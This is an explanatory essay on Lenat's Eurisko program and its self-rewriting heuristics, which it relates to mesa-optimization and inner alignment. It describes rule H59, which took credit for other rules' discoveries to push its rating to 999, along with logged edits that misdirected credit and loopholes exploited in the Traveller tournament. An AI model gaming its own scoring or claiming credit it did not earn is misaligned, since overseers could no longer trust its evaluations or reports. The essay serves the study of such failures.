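# Self-modifying heuristic systems and objective drift without gradient learning

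## The question and the terms it needs

A self-modifying heuristic system is a program that works by rules of thumb and, while it runs, writes, scores and rewrites those rules. The best-known example is Eurisko, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and worked on into the early 1980s. Eurisko designed fleets for a war game, explored elementary mathematics and helped to lay out computer chips. It did not use gradient learning, the method that trains today's neural networks by adjusting a very large set of numbers in small steps. A person could read any of its rules. Even so, Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first rules the program wrote did no useful work and climbed almost to the top of the rating scale by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

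So a program can promote the wrong thing even when every part of it is readable. Is this the same failure that AI safety researchers call mesa-optimization, in which a training process produces a system with its own goal? And can anyone build a self-modifying system that keeps the goal its builders gave it? The answers to both questions depend on how a few terms are defined.

### Rules, ratings and credit

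A heuristic is a rule of thumb about what to try, or how to judge a result, under given conditions. It often helps but is not guaranteed to. One of Eurisko's heuristics was, roughly, to try generalizing any operation that had succeeded many times. The program stored each heuristic as a "unit", a record with named fields for the rule's conditions, actions and history, and it stored concepts such as "set union" or "energy gun" in the same format. Since a heuristic is itself a kind of operation, the rule about generalizing could work on other heuristics as well as on arithmetic. A heuristic that operates on other heuristics is a meta-heuristic. Lenat did not separate meta-heuristics from other heuristics, so a set of rules could operate on its own members.

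A program with many candidate rules and concepts needs a way to choose which ones to spend time on. Eurisko used a rating called Worth, which ran from 0 to 1000. The energy gun, a weapon in the war game, began with a Worth of 500. Its rating fell to 100 over many simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armor to be invulnerable to energy guns, and fleets that relied on the guns lost. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, a journalistic account of the program, compares this process to natural selection.

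The same unit had another rating, MyWorth, which measured how useful the record had been to Eurisko as data. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time on analogies between the energy gun and other weapons and got little from them. Simulated battles determined how good the gun was, but they could not expose a false entry in the tallies behind MyWorth. The program kept these tallies itself, recording how much computing time a unit had wasted, how many interesting analogies had come from it, and how many changes to it had proved useful.

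This kind of bookkeeping is used for credit assignment, which means deciding which components share in the reward for a success. This is an old problem in AI. A chess program that wins after forty moves has to divide the credit among hundreds of decisions, some of which were probably mistakes. Similarly, a dozen rules might have contributed to a good fleet design in Eurisko. Each unit therefore had a field that recorded its creator, either the person who typed it in or the heuristic that produced it. If ratings depend on such records, a rule that can edit them can raise its own rating without changing the work it does, which we call credit capture.

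*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses "self-modification" to mean an agent changing its own source code. In a rule-based system, this can mean adding or deleting a rule, changing a rule's score, or changing the code that calculates the scores. Changing the scoring code alters the standard the program uses to evaluate its rules, while adding or deleting rules leaves that standard fixed.

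The designed objective is what the builders wanted the system to achieve, and the operative objective is what its scoring and selection actually favor. Objective drift is a change over time in the operative objective that moves it away from the designed one. Credit capture is one way this can happen. Another is standard drift, in which the rules that judge components change and the system then selects components for something else. Standard drift is harder to spot than a rule that puts its name on other rules' discoveries, because every component may legitimately meet the new standard.

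### Gradient learning and selection among rules

Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent. Take a neural network that labels photographs. Its behavior depends on a long list of numbers, the weights, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number, *L*. Calculus gives, for every weight, the rate at which *L* would change if that weight moved slightly. Training then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers *L*:

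$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is one weight and η sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions the network labels photographs well, but nobody wrote the procedure its weights encode, and it is hard to read.

Selection among explicit rules changes larger pieces than gradient learning does. The program makes a variant of a rule, for example by dropping a condition or replacing an AND with an OR, then tests and scores it, and keeps or discards it. These changes are discrete, so there is no derivative to follow. The resulting rules are in the same notation the programmers used.

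Rule-based systems are easier to read, but they lack gradient descent's built-in method of assigning credit. In gradient descent, the derivative gives each weight's contribution to the error, using a formula that the weights cannot change. (This does not ensure that *L* measures what the builders care about.) The designers of a rule-based system have to write the credit-assignment procedure themselves, and it may contain mistakes or the system may be able to alter it.

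The two methods still belong together for some purposes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) classes both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as forms of local search. Genetic algorithms combine and discard candidate solutions without calculus, but like gradient descent, they start from something that works to some degree and look for improvements nearby. The paper also introduced the concept of mesa-optimization, and its general definition of the term does not mention gradients.

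### Mesa-optimization

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Outward results do not settle whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search, and the optimizing was done by the person who designed it.

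A base optimizer is a process that searches over algorithms and keeps those that score well on a criterion called the base objective. Often the algorithm it finds will be a set of heuristics that does no optimization. Sometimes, though, the algorithm may itself run a search, as a network would if it compared several plans and picked the one with the best predicted result. Such an algorithm is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", meaning below rather than above), and the criterion by which it picks is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the base optimizer happened to find that performed well in training.

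The paper sets out the relation in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy by its own lights:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

The right-hand expression describes the mesa-optimizer. Given its internal settings θ, it adopts the policy (way of acting) π<sub>θ</sub> that scores highest on the mesa-objective. The left-hand expression describes the base optimizer, which compares settings by how well the resulting policies do on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that comparison only through the behavior it produces. If two mesa-objectives lead to the same behavior throughout training, the base optimizer cannot select for one over the other.

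Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the objectives "reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of a door. They call such a system pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective on past data but not reliably elsewhere. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the programmers intended and the base objective they wrote down.

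Their other comparison is with evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success at passing on their genes. Plants meet that standard with fixed responses and pursue no goals. Humans have brains that plan, and they plan for things like food, company and comfort, which went along with reproduction in the ancestral environment. People mostly do not care how common their genes become, and some decide to have no children. Evolution is the base optimizer, and human brains are mesa-optimizers whose objectives differ from evolution's. They describe this as an evocative analogy that would not survive close scrutiny, but also as something like a proof that the phenomenon can exist. The example is also useful here because evolution does not use gradient descent.

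Why would selection ever favor an algorithm that searches over one that has good reflexes? The paper answers with a toy model. Suppose an environment has *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has a total budget *P* of optimization power, measured in bits (one bit halves the set of remaining candidates). It can spend the budget on reflexes, which it must divide among all *N* situations, or it can spend *f*(*x*) of it on a learned algorithm able to apply *x* bits of search to whatever situation comes up. The power brought to bear on each situation is then

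$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If each bit of built-in search takes a fixed amount *c* of optimization to produce, so that *f*(*x*) = *cx*, the expression becomes *P*/*N* + *x*(1 − *c*/*N*), and adding search increases its value when *N* is larger than *c*. The base optimizer therefore does better to produce reflexes in a narrow environment and a searcher in a sufficiently varied one. The authors say that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and they offer theoretical considerations rather than concrete examples. Still, the argument requires only a selection process with limited resources, so a program that breeds explicit rules could in principle face the same trade-off.

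In deep learning, "mesa-optimizer" means the network itself, if the network carries out an optimization process. The paper warns against reading the term as a subsystem or a small agent inside a larger one. Eurisko's heuristics were literally subsystems, which is one reason it is debatable whether the definition covers them.

### Reflective stability

A self-modifying system's goal may change when the system next revises itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given a choice of how to modify its own code or build a successor, it will only build one that thinks similarly in that regard. His standard example is an agent that values only paperclips. It would build only other paperclip maximizers, so its goal is stable, though that doesn't make it a good goal. He contrasts this with a satisficer, an agent content with any option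 whose expected result clears some threshold. A satisficer will approve of another satisficer as its successor, but it may also approve of a maximizer, whose results would clear the threshold too. Both the definition and the theorems about when idealized agents keep their goals assume an agent that evaluates its possible successors, and Eurisko was not such an agent.

### Why engineered cognition raises the question

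Some people hope to avoid misaligned inner goals by building AI out of parts that humans understand. The AI company Conjecture has proposed this most explicitly. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building systems from simple, comprehensible components that reason in humanlike ways, and minimizing computation that nobody understands, which the company calls "Magic". *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published later that year, gives a reason similar to the mesa-optimization worry. It argues that training a whole policy end to end with gradient descent creates systems whose goals come from "a process we do not understand". The company argues that its approach, done well, would replace the risk of misaligned systems with the risk of people misusing obedient ones.

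Eurisko had no trained network, but its ratings still went wrong. This casts doubt on the simple argument that no hidden goal can form if nothing opaque is trained. Conjecture's own claim is more careful. Its designs keep some trained models, including language models for narrow tasks, and rely on tracking where in the system those models are used. They also keep a human in the loop and rule out autonomous agents. Eurisko's troubles therefore do not refute the proposal, since the company does not have in mind a program that rewrites itself overnight.

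Hubinger and colleagues also favor engineered structure, with reservations. If programmers build the search procedure by hand and let the system learn only the objective, there is less reason for training to produce a hidden search of its own, and the programmers may be able to specify or train the objective directly. But an objective learned from limited data remains underdetermined in situations the data did not cover, so a hand-built search can still pursue a bad objective.

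### Three questions for every case

The systems that followed Eurisko differ widely. Some trade credit among rules in a kind of market, some require a proof before any change, and some use a language model to rewrite their code. We can compare them by asking the same three questions about each.

A self-modifying heuristic system may be able to change its rules, its scores, or the evaluator that assigns those scores. The system is useful because it can rewrite its rules, but access to the scores makes credit capture possible, and access to the evaluator makes standard drift possible. A protected evaluator is scoring code that the rest of the system cannot rewrite. This protection blocks direct changes to the evaluator, but whether it also secures the scores depends on who writes the records that the evaluator reads.

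*Does any component search for ways to reach a goal of its own?* A component searches if it lists possible actions, predicts how each would affect its rating and picks the best one. A rule that fires whenever its condition holds does not search, even if its rating rises as a result. Both could produce the same history of ratings, so telling them apart requires reading the code. This is easier with explicit rules than with neural networks, whose limited interpretability was one reason Hubinger and colleagues gave for expecting mesa-optimizers to be hard to recognize.

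*Does the divergence survive further self-modification?* If the program deletes the bad rule in the next round of revisions, the divergence was a bug. But if the rule's inflated rating helps determine which rules the program copies, each round may spread the fault. A divergence can therefore last through many revisions even if the program has no goal of its own to defend.

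## How Eurisko generated, rated and rewrote its own heuristics

### Why AM stopped finding things

Eurisko was Lenat's second discovery program. The first, AM, explored elementary mathematics in the mid-1970s. It began with a few ideas from set theory and invented new concepts by altering the ones it had. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981), a draft paper from Lenat's group at Stanford, describes how AM worked. AM kept a list of tasks, called an agenda, ranked by how interesting they looked, and repeatedly carried out the task at the top. Each task either created a new unit or filled in one of the named fields, or "slots", of an existing unit. In this way AM progressed from sets to numbers and then to conjectures about numbers, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

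Many of AM's concepts were good because mathematics happened to match the programming language Lisp well. Each concept had a definition, a short piece of Lisp that tested whether something was an example of it. For instance, the definition of "set of sets" checked that an object was a set and that each of its elements was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places defined "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Lenat concluded that AM had been wandering through the space of small Lisp procedures. Many mathematical ideas have short expressions in Lisp, so a small change to one short procedure often produced another useful one.

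This stopped working as AM built concepts on top of concepts. Definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to a half-page procedure seldom produced anything useful. Better heuristics might have guided the changes, but AM's were fixed. They had been written for set theory, and AM kept reasoning in set-theory terms after it had reached numbers. Unlike a person learning a new subject, AM could not develop new heuristics for the subjects it invented.

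Lenat treated heuristics as one more field for a program to explore. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) sets out the model of discovery behind Eurisko. A researcher gathers examples, looks for patterns, tests hypotheses and then defines new terms that make the best hypotheses shorter to state. AM already followed this cycle. Because of how AM had behaved, Lenat added two steps that occur less often: forming new heuristics from hindsight, and changing the notation that holds the knowledge. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* describes heuristics as "compiled hindsight". Changing the notation turned out to make new heuristics possible.

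### Splitting a heuristic into small slots

In 1976 Lenat let AM's heuristics operate on each other, and the results were repeatedly terrible. Each heuristic had one slot for its conditions (IF) and one for its actions (THEN), and many of these slots held more than a page of Lisp. Operations that had worked on two-line definitions now changed one symbol in a page of code, and the altered rules were usually useless or worse.

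Lenat did not consider changing the slots until 1979. He looked for code that many of the existing rules shared, such as code that printed a message just before the rule finished. He moved these messages into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint and left out the details they all shared. After he had done this for many kinds of test and action, no heuristic had an IF or a THEN slot any more. The average code in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and the old operations began to produce valid heuristics.

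The shorter code and the labels both helped. Each slot held code of a known type. The slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for instance, held a series of calls that create new units, and those calls should take about ten seconds per unit. An operation that altered this slot could therefore insert something of the right type, whereas a page of unlabeled Lisp gave no indication of what type was needed.

One of Eurisko's own heuristics, H1, shows the format. Its job was to find actions that occasionally produced something valuable but mostly produced junk, and to propose more specialized versions of them. Some of its slots appear in a log of a run in March 1981, which Lenat (1981) kept among his files at Stanford:

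| Slot of H1 | Contents |
|---|---|
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | A quick check that the item has some recorded uses |
| IfTrulyRelevant | The full condition |
| ThenConjecture | Code that records the conjecture that specialized versions may do better |
| ThenAddToAgenda | Code that proposes the task of finding them and names the rule to credit |
| ThenPrintToUser | The message that explains the proposal |
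| Applics | A list of past uses ("applications") and their results |
| Worth | The rating |

Every type of slot also had a unit, with a rating, a creator and a definition, so Eurisko could create new types of slot with the methods it used for everything else. The Parts slot had held only a few entries per unit, but when Eurisko worked on chip design, the new devices had dozens of parts and sometimes hundreds. One heuristic detected slots that had become much fuller than average, and another suggested ways to divide them. Eurisko replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions, wires and so on. On average it created one new type of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat thought that without this growth the code in the slots would become long again and the program would get stuck as AM had.

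### Topics, tasks and rules

Eurisko ran three nested loops. In each loop, the program selected something to work on, worked on it, and then reviewed what had happened in a post-mortem.

The outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for anything from minutes to (rarely) days of computing time. AM had used a single agenda, but Eurisko gave each topic its own. Lenat's reason was that discoveries tend to come in bursts, so a program that drops a topic whenever progress slows will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. The set of topics could also change. In one run the program split Games into an agenda for the war game Traveller and another for all other games, then merged them again days later, when it was running out of things to try in Traveller.

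The middle loop chose a task, such as finding examples of a concept. Each task had a numerical priority and a list of reasons for doing it. These reasons often became outdated while the task waited, and new ones seldom appeared at the last moment, so a recheck almost always lowered the priority or left it unchanged. Eurisko therefore rechecked only the task at the top of the agenda instead of the whole list. If that task fell below the next one, Eurisko put it back and rechecked the new top task.

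To carry out a task, Eurisko collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept or to any of its generalizations, and set limits on time and memory. Other things being equal, it preferred specific rules to general ones, fast rules to slow ones, and high-Worth rules to low-Worth ones. In a post-mortem, it recorded how many rules had succeeded and what resources they had used. A failed task usually went back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

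At the start of the March 1981 log, Eurisko tried to find examples of perfect squares (task 2) but stalled because it had no record of ever squaring a number. It therefore applied the squaring operation 200 times (task 3), then returned to perfect squares and collected 200 examples from the results (task 4).

The inner loop chose individual heuristics and ran them. Each heuristic was supposed to take about a minute. Eurisko tried the heuristic's quick check first, then its full condition, and ran its Then slots if it passed both. In the post-mortem at this level, Eurisko recorded only the time and space used and any new units.

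Lenat stored these loops as units too, because he wanted Eurisko to rewrite its own control code. He reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs", so in practice the program improved its heuristics and the vocabulary they were written in, while the loops stayed as people had written them. Storing the loops as units still helped Eurisko detect probable infinite loops, by comparing a running function's resource use with its usual level. It also let Eurisko find new rules whose quick check was slower than the full condition, which happened many times with rules that other heuristics had written.

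### Rules about rules

Because Eurisko represented rules and concepts in the same format, the heuristic H1 could specialize a mathematical operation, another heuristic or itself. Lenat did not make meta-heuristics a separate category because he thought a category should exist only if it brought some advantage.

During one run, Eurisko defined the class of rules that can operate on other rules. It kept the class because it found a strong regularity in how these rules behave, which is that they usually take much longer to run on a heuristic than on an ordinary concept. Lenat called this unfortunate for his philosophy, but found it easy to explain in hindsight. To test a new kind of number, a program looks at some examples. To test a new heuristic, it may have to let the heuristic produce a dozen concepts and then test each of those, which takes about ten times the effort. A self-modifying program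 therefore gets the slowest and scarcest evidence about the rules that most affect its future behavior.

The heuristics also formed a hierarchy from general to specific. All-purpose methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, were at the top, and hundreds of rules that mentioned particular things, such as perfect numbers or nuclear dampers (a defense in Traveller), were near the bottom. The all-purpose methods had fairly low Worths because few of them had ever produced a useful result.

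### What the two ratings measured

Eurisko rated the energy gun as a weapon in a slot called Worth, and rated its own record of the gun in a separate slot called MyWorth. The prefix "My" marked facts about the record itself. For example, MyCreator held the name of whoever had typed in the record, while a slot called Creator would have held the name of the gun's inventor.

Eurisko's ratings did not record the reasons for their values. As the energy gun's Worth declined, Eurisko wrote a heuristic that a weapon unable to hit at one of the two ranges is probably not worth having in large numbers. Energy guns cannot hit at long range, but Lenat says the main problem was armor. The program had rated the gun accurately and drawn the wrong lesson, but it happened to produce a heuristic that Lenat considered good.

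The two ratings are harder to tell apart for a heuristic than for a gun. A simulation can test whether a gun helps win battles, but a heuristic is meant to help Eurisko make discoveries, so its value in its own domain is largely its usefulness to the program. Often no outside test existed, and the evidence was Eurisko's own records of which heuristic had produced what and how well the products had done.

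### H12 and the rules against repeating a mistake

Lenat's fullest example of Eurisko rewriting a heuristic concerns a rule called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, which triggered the heuristic about generalizing successful operations. That heuristic added the task of finding generalizations of H12 to the agenda.

Several heuristics applied to this task and produced candidates. H12's quick check, the slot IfPotentiallyRelevant, contained a list of conditions joined by AND, and one heuristic replaced the AND with OR. The new rule, H12′, passed its quick check if any one of the conditions held, whereas H12 required all of them.

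Eurisko then tried H12′ and kept records. H12′ passed the quick check much more often than H12 but passed the full condition no more often, so the extra passes led to no additional useful work. The new check was not noticeably faster either. When Eurisko detected this, it deleted H12′.

Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. These included rules against replacing AND with OR in any of a heuristic's If slots, generalizing a heuristic's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and changing the main connective in a slot. All of them fit the evidence, because one failure was not enough to identify which feature of the change had caused it. Most were likely to be wrong or too sweeping, so Eurisko applied each one only with a certain probability and kept detailed records of its performance. The rule about AND and OR eventually became permanent, as did a variant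 of the rule about IfPotentiallyRelevant.

The procedure serves some of the same purpose as the derivative in gradient descent. It finds which part of a change caused the harm by writing down rival explanations and testing them over many later decisions. It worked well here because the program could easily measure the harm by counting how often H12′ fired and timing its checks. The new rules also limited which heuristics Eurisko could write from then on.

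### A mutation from the March 1981 log

The log records ordinary work, unlike the H12 story that Lenat chose to publish. It starts at 1:28 a.m. on 20 March 1981. By task 17 Eurisko was working on H1, a heuristic designed to detect records with a few valuable results and a large majority of junk. H1's own record of specializations fit that pattern, so H1 proposed specializing itself.

In task 18, a heuristic called H5 picked five of H1's slots to change, and each became a separate task. Task 27 dealt with the slot IfPotentiallyRelevant, which the program had chosen randomly, according to the log. The original code in this slot checked that an item had some recorded applications ("Applics"). Eurisko replaced "Applics" with "DirectApplics", a narrower category, creating a new heuristic, H1-5, that was the same as H1 except for a stricter quick check. The task carried the note "CreditTo H5 H1",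 which credited the rule that had picked the slot and the rule that had proposed the work.

Another heuristic, H4, then scheduled a task to look for uses of H1-5, because new units need evidence. At task 137 Eurisko returned to H1, and H1 and its five variants all fired. Each printed the same message and made a nearly identical proposal to specialize H1. One of these proposals, task 139, was credited to H1-5 and led to another variant of H1 at task 146. H1-5 had therefore received credit for a new variant less than 120 tasks after a random substitution created it.

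Most of the other changes were less meaningful. One new version of H1 differed only in the number that controlled when a message appeared on the screen. Another only dropped the word "a" from the rule's short English description, "Specialize a sometimes-useful action". Because the slots were small, most changed rules still worked, but they were not necessarily better.

### What the program found

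Eurisko began in mathematics with about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics. Lenat had condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into these 50 with the help of Woodrow Bledsoe and Herbert Simon. After running for about 500 hours, Eurisko had considered another thousand concepts. It rated 200 of them interesting by its own measures, and people who later inspected them agreed. These included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot, 4 of which only heuristics could have.

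One of the heuristics came from number theory. Multiplying numbers is quick, but the inverse operation, finding every way to factor a number, is slow. Eurisko generalized from a couple of such cases to the rule that if a program will use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. This is good advice about computing, but Lenat was disappointed that Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that earlier mathematicians had left few that were easy to find, or that the traditional way he had organized the concepts was too rigid.

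Eurisko had some success at changing itself after Lenat gave it units describing Lisp functions and parts of its own code. It conjectured, correctly, that the fast equality test EQ was a special case of the slower test EQUAL, then went through its code swapping one for the other. Most replacements of EQ by EQUAL were useless, and most of the reverse replacements introduced bugs, but a few improved the program. The changes succeeded only in functions that Lenat had broken into units with small slots.

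Eurisko also did well at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a compact device that computed two logical functions at once. Only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as the Traveller work.

### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success was in *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a version of the science-fiction game Traveller in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet and then fight with it. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 parameters with around ten possible values each, giving about 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. Fighting took little skill, so fleet design usually decided the battle. Lenat added 146 units to describe the game, and typed in the energy gun on 4 June 1981, a month before the national tournament.

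Lenat gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast, moderately armored ships, each with one huge weapon. The game's designers had concluded from their own mathematical model that about twenty giant ships was best. Eurisko altered the fleet, discarded illegal designs and simulated a battle between the old version and the new one, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It then compared the winner with the loser, wrote several candidate rules that would each have favored the winner, and checked them against records of past battles. If more than one rule passed, it built fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all the rules involved but lowered their ratings.

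The changes were random at first, but later the new rules guided them toward more armor and more, smaller ships. One general rule that emerged was to choose a value that is nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100, most of them slow, heavily armored and covered in small missile weapons. Some of the oddest designs came from accidents. In one simulation a tiny lifeboat survived round after round because nothing could hit it, so Eurisko included a ship of that kind. In case an opponent had one too, it then searched for a ship that could destroy it, and found an unarmored design with very slow engines and a single, easily aimed weapon.

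The fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. A typical opponent brought about 20 large ships against Eurisko's 96. In the first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost about 15 ships and the opponent lost 5. By the end of the fourth, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had 1. Its second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to remove the features the fleet had relied on. Eurisko kept most of its general heuristics, designed a fleet of very fast ships with no armor, and won again.

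Lenat openly acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship could fight as before. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so the scoring matched his goal. If he had wanted insights into naval warfare, the same search under the same rules would have misled him.

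Eurisko had spent about 1,300 hours of processor time on Traveller by the time Lenat wrote his paper. About every twelve machine hours, usually in the morning after a night's run, he went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Eurisko produced the new designs, but Lenat did part of the selection that shaped its heuristics. According to Greiner's draft from March 1981, users at that time made almost all of the significant changes to the system itself.

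The tournaments are the strongest evidence for Eurisko, since outsiders ran them and the opponents wanted to win. Most of the other evidence comes from Lenat's account, which nobody outside his circle could check against the program for forty years.

### The recovered code and the question of Worth

Lenat said in later life that he had kept no copy of AM or Eurisko. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer who goes by White_Flame noticed that Lenat's thesis listed the names of AM's files, and searched for them. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files were in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, along with files for Eurisko and Traveller. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password until he died. Another programmer, seveno4, later got Eurisko running with almost no changes in Medley Interlisp, a revived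 version of the Lisp system Lenat used, and published instructions for doing so.

The code matters because Lenat's 1983 paper gives no formula for Worth. It describes what the ratings reflect, but not how many points a success earned or what received them. The March 1981 log, from the same archive as the code, contains several of the missing details.

H1's rating appears twice, as 705 at task 143 and 707 at task 151. In between, tasks 144 and 147 each created a new unit and listed H1 among the rules to credit. This suggests a rule gained about a point whenever a task that credited it produced something new. Two readings are too few to establish the formula, and other events may have changed the rating in between. If so, H1 was rewarded for task 147, which deleted the word "a", before anyone knew whether the new unit was any good.

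Worth could also change by mutation. It was a slot like any other, so Eurisko sometimes picked it at random and wrote in a new number. Task 143 produced a copy of H1 with a Worth of 291, and task 151 produced one with a Worth of 127, neither number based on a test of the copy.

The rule for removing failures is clearer. Someone, presumably Lenat, interrupted the run and opened a heuristic called H2 in an editor, so part of its code appears in the log. After each task that had created new units, H2 checked the rules credited with them for any with a history of producing units that nothing had ever been able to use. If such a rule's Worth was 175 or less, H2 ran a set of "hindsight" rules on it and then deleted it. The H12 story follows the same sequence, in which Eurisko learned from a failed rule and then removed it. H2 may have lowered the rating in another slot, ThenCompute, but the editor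 abbreviated that slot's contents. The program now runs again, so anyone can trace the changes to Worth function by function.

According to the log, Eurisko could also alter the slots and code behind its ratings. At task 47 it created Worth-2, a variant of the Worth slot. At task 155 it produced a version of H1 that stored the rating of each new conjecture in Worth-2, where a rule that looked up Worth might not find it. Task 153 changed the slot ThenAddToAgenda, which contained the instruction to credit H1, so that the credit went to H1-2, an earlier variant that had not earned it. Random substitution produced both changes by accident, and neither rule searched for a way to raise a score. But credit depended on names written inside code that Eurisko could edit, and H59 exploited records of this kind by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries.

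## How Eurisko's ratings came apart from what they were meant to measure

### The rule that signed other rules' work

Lenat's 1983 paper gives one paragraph to H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote. Its Worth quickly rose to 999, almost the highest possible value. Lenat's group examined it with some excitement but could not at first understand what made it so good. After monitoring it closely, Lenat reports, they found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

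Lenat does not print H59's code, date the episode or explain how the rule arose. H59 may be slightly older than the three heuristics he typed in for the war game Traveller in 1981, which are numbered H61, H62 and H63, but this assumes that the numbers follow the order of creation.

*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981), the log of the March 1981 run, suggests how a rule like H59 could appear by accident. Heuristics in that run routinely recorded their names on what they produced, so a variant could lose the code that did something useful and keep the code that recorded a name. This is a guess about H59's origin, but it requires only random edits like those in the log.

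According to the log, when H1 proposed a conjecture about a concept, its code set the conjecture's Worth to the average of two numbers. The first depended on the evidence, namely how close the concept's share of good results was to one in ten. The second was the average of the concept's Worth and H1's own. A conjecture from a highly rated heuristic therefore had a higher Worth before anyone had tested it. At task 23, a random substitution replaced H1's name with H1-2's in this calculation, creating a variant whose conjectures would get part of their Worth from a different heuristic's rating. If the conjectures that H59 signed were rated in a similar way, a high Worth did not always mean that the discovery was good.

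### An illustration with numbers

Nobody has published the rule Eurisko used to update Worth, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose Eurisko makes 20 good conjectures and, for each one, adds 10 points to the Worth of every listed discoverer. A heuristic credited only for the two conjectures it helped make gains 20 points, while H59, which helped make none but added its name to all 20, gains 200.

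| Rule | Good conjectures it helped to make | Times listed | Points gained | Points gained if two listed rules split the 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 2 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| H59 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 100 |

Under the simple scheme, a rule *r* gains

$$\Delta W(r) = 10 \, n(r)$$

where *n*(*r*) is the number of good conjectures that list *r*. The builders wanted to reward *c*(*r*), the number of good conjectures to which *r* contributed. The two counts are equal as long as every rule signs only its own work, and in that case the ratings are fair. H59 raised *n* to its maximum and left *c* at zero. The scoring arithmetic worked correctly throughout.

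The last column assumes that each conjecture has one real discoverer, which shares the points with H59. Splitting the points slows H59's gains but also halves the reward for the rule that made the discovery, so H59 still gains ten times as much as that rule.

In the log, H1 seemed to gain about a point for each new unit credited to it. At that rate, a rule starting at 700, roughly H1's rating, would need about 300 credits to reach 999. Few rules could have legitimately received that many, since Eurisko found only about 200 interesting concepts in 500 hours of mathematics. Lenat says H59 rose quickly, so a good conjecture may have added more than a point, or the formula may have changed after March.

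### What a rating of 999 did

The harm came from how Eurisko used the ratings and the records, and the conjectures H59 signed were not damaged. The program preferred high-Worth heuristics when several applied to a task, so H59 would tend to run before rules that did useful work. H1 set the priority of a task it proposed by averaging its own Worth with that of the concept concerned. A task about a concept rated 500 would then have a priority of about 600 if proposed by a rule rated 700, and about 750 if proposed by one rated 999. Lenat does not say whether H59 proposed any tasks, but a descendant of it might have.

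A high rating also protected a rule from deletion. H2, the heuristic that deleted producers of garbage, checked the "Creditors" of each new unit to find the rules responsible, so a rule that added its name to other rules' work could be penalized as well as rewarded. H59 avoided most of this risk because it added its name only to conjectures with high Worth. Even with a bad record, its own Worth would have been far above 175, the level at which H2 deleted rules.

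If Eurisko counted H59's signatures as successes, its heuristic about generalizing successful operations would have applied to H59 too and could have produced a generalized copy. That copy might have signed concepts or heuristics as well as conjectures. Lenat does not report that this happened.

The false signatures also made Eurisko's records misleading. Lenat had Eurisko keep records about its own units, despite the memory they used, so that heuristics could later look for patterns in them, such as what all of a new rule's attempts had in common. A heuristic that looked for patterns in H59's record would attribute to H59 the methods of every good rule in the system.

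H59 is a case of credit capture, as defined at the start. The designed objective was for heuristics to help make discoveries, but the scoring favored heuristics that were credited with discoveries. The two criteria had always been different, but they gave similar results until H59 took credit for discoveries it had not helped make. Whether H59 also counts as a mesa-optimizer depends on whether it searched for anything.

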